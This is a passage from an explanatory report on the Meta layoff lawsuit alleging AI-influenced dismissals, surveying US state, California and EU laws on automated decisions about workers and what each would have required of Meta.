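Another judge could also copy the order that Meta explain "how and why" it had selected those four people. Meta complied within six days. An employer could reasonably object to doing this for thousands of employees, but it is a modest burden for a few people facing an urgent deadline. When workers in arbitration ask for documents, they could cite Orrick's statement that discovery would be necessary to test the credibility of Meta's witnesses.

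Lawyers who represent workers disagree about how much effect the case will have. Brian Markovitz expects the arbitrations to set little precedent, but he told Black that the suit was part of a "wave of the future" and predicted a "large battleground" over AI in employment during the next ten years. Christine Webber and other plaintiffs' lawyers told Wiessner that a widely predicted wave of such cases has not yet arrived because of arbitration and the difficulty of getting evidence. Both views could be right if more workers bring claims but most do so in private.

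Starr, in *Meta Layoff Suit Serves As Early Test Of AI Bias Claims*, treats the case as a lesson for plaintiffs in what evidence to preserve. Meta cut off its employees' access on the morning it notified them, so anyone who had not already copied their own reviews, or noted what a manager said about their leave, would have had to ask Meta for the records.

Lawyers for employers have mostly treated the case as a warning, even though Meta won the first round. Carlton Fields stressed that the merits were still undecided and that the suit showed the risks of using AI in decisions about workers. Fisher Phillips, writing about Workday in 2025, expected fewer federal enforcement cases over disparate impact but more private lawsuits and claims by state agencies. It also warned that courts may treat a screening system as one "unified policy" even if employers use it differently.

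That last point would help the Meta plaintiffs more if they did not have to arbitrate separately.

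## Laws on automated decisions about workers and what they would have revealed

Discrimination law mostly helps workers after they have lost a job. Several newer laws are meant to protect them earlier by requiring employers to tell workers about software or check it for bias. These laws would have done little for a Meta employee who received a layoff email on 20 May 2026. Most had not yet taken effect, and New York City's law, which requires a bias audit, does not cover dismissals. Of the American laws in the table, only Illinois's was in force that day and required employers to give notice of AI use in a dismissal.

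| Law | Status in December 2026 | Dismissals? | Role software must play | What employers must do | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force since 2023 | No | Replace human judgment or outweigh other criteria | Yearly bias audit, published summary, advance notice | The city |
| Illinois, Human Rights Act amendment | In force since 1 January 2026 | Yes | Any use of AI | Give notice | State agency and workers |
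| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Starts 1 January 2027 | Unclear | "Materially influence" the decision | Notice, explanation, human review, records for three years | Attorney general |
| California privacy rules | Duties on automated decisions start 1 January 2027 | Yes | Decide without real human involvement | Notice, access to information, sometimes an opt-out | Privacy agency and attorney general |
| California, SB 947 | Starts 1 July 2027 | Yes | Be what the employer "primarily" relied on | Human check, notice, description of the data | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors |
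| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | In force since 2018 | Yes | Decide alone | Explanation, human review on request | Data protection authorities and individuals |
| EU AI Act | EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay it | Yes | Be a tool intended for such decisions | Notice, human oversight, logs, explanation | National authorities |

### New York City and Illinois

New York City's Local Law 144 applies when an employer uses software to screen job applicants, or employees seeking promotion, for positions in the city. An independent auditor must have tested the software for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software at least ten business days before using it.

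The plaintiffs claim that Meta broke this law by failing to test its systems. The law does not cover layoffs, so the claim looks weak unless Meta also used those systems for hiring or promotion in New York.

Even an audit of the layoff might have found nothing, because the city's audits compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity, but not by disability or leave. In the invented company described earlier, which laid off 20 percent of leave-takers and 10 percent of everyone else, 88.8 percent of women and 89.4 percent of men kept their jobs. An auditor would report a ratio of 0.99, which looks almost perfectly fair. The law also sets no pass mark, so an employer can keep using a tool that does badly.

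Illinois's amendment covers nearly every employer with staff in the state and applies to discharge, among other decisions. It forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group. Failing to tell employees about the AI is a separate violation. The protected groups include people with family responsibilities, which might help a father who took leave to care for a baby.

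At least one of the Meta plaintiffs lives in Illinois. If Meta used AI in the selection, it should have notified that person. If AI played no part, as Meta has sworn, it did not have to give notice about AI in the layoff, although it might have had to for using AI in performance reviews. Published accounts mention no such notice. The law requires no bias check beforehand, and an employee would learn little about her own case from a general sentence in a staff handbook that the company "may use AI".

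### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required employers to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. A federal court blocked its enforcement with a temporary restraining order on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May, six days before Meta's layoff notices.

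Colorado's new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It also drops the required impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. An employer must give notice before using a covered tool and, after an adverse result, has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role. The affected person can correct wrong data and ask for human review, but EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, notes that this review is available only in some cases and that many industries are exempt.

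Under Colorado's act, a tool counts if it "materially influences" a decision, and ranking or scoring people can be enough, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). That is a fairly low threshold, but it is unclear whether the act covers dismissals. The text published by the Colorado General Assembly covers "employment or an employment opportunity that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship." A layoff ends such a relationship. The word "employment" might still include layoffs, but the examples Ogletree Deakins gives employers are hiring, promotion and pay.

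Only the attorney general can enforce the act. Until 2030, employers generally get 60 days to fix a violation, unless it was knowing or repeated. Workers can still sue for discrimination under existing law, as Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) points out. None of the 26 plaintiffs lives in Colorado, so the act would probably not have helped them even if it had been in force.

### California's privacy rules

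California's privacy regulations treat dismissal as a significant decision, and they clearly cover a company of Meta's size. They took effect at the beginning of 2026, but their duties on automated decisions begin a year later. Wilson Turner Kosmo's *June 2026 Legislative Update* (2026) describes the regulations as already imposing new requirements, while *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) gives a start date of 1 January 2027.

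Those duties apply only if software makes the decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if she knows how to interpret the software's output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. If a director did all this, the company would not have to give anyone a notice, even if the director followed the software's ranking for every employee.

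Another part of the regulations applies even if people make the final decisions. It requires a business to write a risk assessment if it uses software to infer how well employees perform from systematic observation of them. The productivity score that the plaintiffs describe closely matches this use. If Meta began such scoring in 2026, it should have written the assessment first, and the plaintiffs could ask for it in discovery. If the scoring began earlier, Meta has until the end of 2027 to write the assessment. The assessment would have to weigh risks to employees, but the rules do not require a company to test whether taking leave lowers their scores.

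Employees in California can also ask a company for the personal information it holds about them, and the company normally has 45 days to answer. A plaintiff there could have tried to get her own scores with such a request, though not her colleagues', without waiting for an arbitrator.

### SB 7 and SB 947

In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated decisions about workers. He objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools," according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). State senator Jerry McNerney then wrote a successor, SB 947, which Newsom signed on 30 September 2026. It applies to public and private employers but covers only their employees, not independent contractors.

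Legislators weakened the bill considerably before it passed. The table compares the version in the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) with the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

| | Bill in April 2026 | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| When a dismissed worker gets a notice | Software assisted the decision | The employer primarily relied on software |
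| Human check | Independent investigation | Corroboration, for example with a manager's evaluation |
| What the worker can request | Up to 12 months of her data, the software's output and supporting evidence | A description of her data |
| Who can sue | Workers, the Labor Commissioner and prosecutors | The Labor Commissioner and prosecutors |

A dismissed Meta employee's main question is whether a scoring system helped her director choose her. The April version would have required Meta to tell her in writing, when it dismissed her, if the system had helped at all. The enacted law would require this only if the system was the main basis for the choice.

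The human reviewer might not notice that leave had lowered a score. In the earlier example, Ruth's 16 weeks of leave counted as zeros. A reviewer who opened her files would find only ten weeks of code, which would seem to confirm the low score. The law forbids an employer to use a score that the reviewer finds "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading," but a reviewer who did not know about her leave would miss the problem.

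SB 947 also bans some uses of automated systems, regardless of how much weight the software carried in a decision. Employers may not use an automated system to violate employment or civil rights law, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and then act against them. These bans would cover a score that unlawfully penalised leave, but someone would first have to discover it.

Enforcement could be useful even though the penalty is only $500. The Labor Commissioner can investigate and order temporary relief to "maintain the status quo," which the Meta workers asked Orrick for. Like the EEOC, the commissioner is not a party to Meta's arbitration agreements, so it could bring a case in open court. Workers might also be able to sue for the penalties under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees enforce many labour laws on the state's behalf, although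 SB 947 does not mention the act.

Once someone shows that an employer used software to make certain decisions, the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. That would reverse the situation in July, when gaps in the evidence counted against the workers. But the clause that shifts the burden of proof refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision," while the rest of the law refers to disciplinary or termination decisions, so an employer could argue that the burden does not shift for dismissals.

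### Other California bills

AB 1018 would have come closer to forcing a check beforehand because, according to Carlton Fields, it included a requirement similar to New York's bias audit. It was still a proposal in the summer of 2026, and it was not among the four workplace AI laws that Newsom signed on 30 September (Xinhua, *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks*, 2026). If it did not pass before the two-year legislative session ended, its supporters would have to reintroduce it.

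SB 951, which Newsom did sign, requires employers to include information about AI in their advance notices of mass layoffs when AI wholly or substantially causes the layoff by replacing or automating jobs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) says the bill is meant to measure how many jobs automation eliminates. The bill therefore concerns why a company cuts jobs, not how it chooses whom to dismiss. Meta said it was cutting staff to help pay for other investments, which is different from replacing them with AI, so it could probably have sent the same notice under SB 951.

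Of the other two laws, one restricts AI monitoring that infers emotions or collects data from the nervous system, and the other generally bans technological surveillance in workplace bathrooms. Neither would have stopped Meta from recording keystrokes.

### The European Union

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to face important decisions "based solely on automated processing," with some exceptions. Where an exception applies, they can usually ask for human review, give their side and contest the result. The Amsterdam court showed in the Uber drivers' case that an employer cannot avoid the rule by adding a symbolic reviewer.

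The EU's highest court widened the rule in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else, such as a bank deciding on a loan, "draws strongly" on it. A dismissed worker could argue that a productivity score works the same way. But SCHUFA sold its scores to other companies, and the reasoning is less certain to apply to a score that an employer calculates for its own managers.

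The GDPR's right of access may matter more, because it applies even if people made the decision. A Meta employee in Dublin who got the email in May could have asked for her ratings, her token counts and any scores attached to her name. Meta would normally have had a month to reply, or up to three months for a complex request. She might have had to sue for the answer, as the Uber drivers did, but she could have made the request without first starting an arbitration.

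The text of the AI Act goes further. It classes AI tools as high-risk if they are intended for decisions about promotion or dismissal, or for monitoring and evaluating workers. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using such a tool, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. Workers can also ask for an explanation of the tool's role in a decision that seriously affected them. Tools that do not materially influence decisions are exempt unless they profile people, which includes scoring individuals on their performance.

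A company that builds a high-risk tool for its own use must also meet the developer's duties, such as examining the training data for bias. If Meta had built a ranking system for layoffs, the act would have required notice and some check beforehand. A general assistant such as Metamate is harder to classify because Meta did not present it as a tool for choosing whom to dismiss.

These duties were not in force in May 2026. They were due to begin that August, but EU bodies reached a political agreement in May to delay the act, Goodwin reports. The European Commission had proposed moving the duties for workplace tools to December 2027 at the latest.

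### When a person makes the final decision

Whether many of these laws apply depends on how much the software contributed to the decision. Suppose a director has to cut five of 50 engineers and can see a software ranking of them. The table shows which laws would probably apply if all of them were in force where she worked.

| Law | She approves the bottom five unread | She checks other information but gives the ranking most weight | The ranking is one minor factor |
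|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy rules | Yes | No | No |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Uncertain | No |
| California, SB 947 | Yes, and it bans this | Yes | No |
| Colorado, if dismissals count | Yes | Yes | Uncertain |
| Illinois | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act, if the tool was meant for this | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Laws aimed at software that acts alone address a real problem. The Senate committee's analysis of SB 947 describes a contractor in Los Angeles named Mr Diallo, whose manager was laid off before renewing his contract in a new computer system. The software treated him as a former employee, cancelled his access and sent orders to escort him from the building. His managers could not stop it and took three weeks to find out why.

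The Meta dispute concerns decisions by people who had numbers in front of them, which seem to be more common than decisions by software alone. Supporters of SB 947 cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that sells help with CVs, in which 60 percent of managers said they used AI for decisions about workers, such as raises and layoffs. A fifth of those managers let AI make final decisions without human input. The survey is only rough evidence, but it suggests that a rule limited to software acting alone would not cover most managers who use AI for these decisions.

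Meta says that people made the decisions. If those people had real discretion, several of these laws would therefore not apply. The laws are even harder to apply to the plaintiffs' most plausible theory, that software shaped the ratings directors relied on. SB 947 would probably not treat a manager's rating as software output, even if the manager had looked at a count of AI-written code. Like California's anti-discrimination rules, it also excludes databases, so Meta could again argue that its token dashboards are exempt. A label such as "AI Native" looks more like the classifications the law covers.

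Employers also decide, at least initially, whether software mattered enough to require a notice. An employee who gets no notice cannot tell whether her employer used no software, used it only a little or broke the law. Holland & Hart advises companies to keep a record of how managers reviewed a ranking. That record would help an investigator later, but the employee would learn nothing from it when she lost her job.

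There is a reasonable case for some threshold, because almost every office decision now involves software, and an employee who received a notice about each use would soon stop reading them. Illinois's law avoids the gap by covering any use of AI, but employers there can often comply with a notice too general to be informative. The April version of SB 947 was a better compromise because it required notices only for discipline and dismissal, and each notice had to address the individual worker's case.

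### Objections from employers

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce said SB 947 would impose heavy compliance costs on companies of every size and "any misstep would lead to costly litigation." They also warned that it would discourage companies from building tools that could reduce bias. The argument about litigation is now much weaker because legislators later removed the clause allowing workers to sue directly.

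The groups complained that SB 947 undid amendments that lawmakers had made to SB 7, while the Assembly committee called the bill "significantly narrower" than SB 7. Both had a point. SB 947 dropped the requirement that employers give notice before using software, and it no longer covered job applicants. But the committee's list of ways the bill was narrower includes two stricter provisions, on uncorroborated scores and on the information workers could request.

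The dispute in Colorado is about vague terms and timing. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the state's October draft went beyond the statute in defining when software materially influences a decision. He said the attorney general's promise to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations" was not binding. He also asked for a cost estimate and at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. EPIC and two other groups urged Colorado to strengthen the same rules.

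Meta's case makes the objection to differing state rules easy to understand, since the 26 plaintiffs come from seven jurisdictions. An employer that relied on a ranking might have to give one notice in Illinois, a different one in California and none in Florida. SB 947 reduces the overlap slightly by excusing employers that follow its notice rules from similar rules in other California laws. It doesn't excuse them from the privacy regulations, so a company like Meta would still have to follow both sets of rules.

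### Federal attempts to override state laws

A single federal standard would solve that problem, but the federal government has put more effort into limiting state rules than into writing its own for employers. A budget bill included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws until the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it in July 2025. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and he criticised Colorado's law by name in the order.

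An executive order cannot cancel a state law. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling, and no federal statute overriding these employment rules is known as of early December 2026. Pressure from the administration was still among the concerns that led Colorado to rewrite its law, according to Goodwin. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may also delay the new version, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

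California has moved in the opposite direction. In a statement from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, contrasted Newsom's signing of the bills with the "self-regulation" that Trump had praised at the White House a day earlier.

No known bill or official action cites the Meta suit. The committee analyses of SB 947 and SB 951 predate the suit, although the legislature held its final votes on SB 947 seven weeks after the workers filed it. A federal override of state AI laws would leave most of the plaintiffs' case intact, because their main leave, disability and sex discrimination claims rest on federal statutes that do not mention AI.
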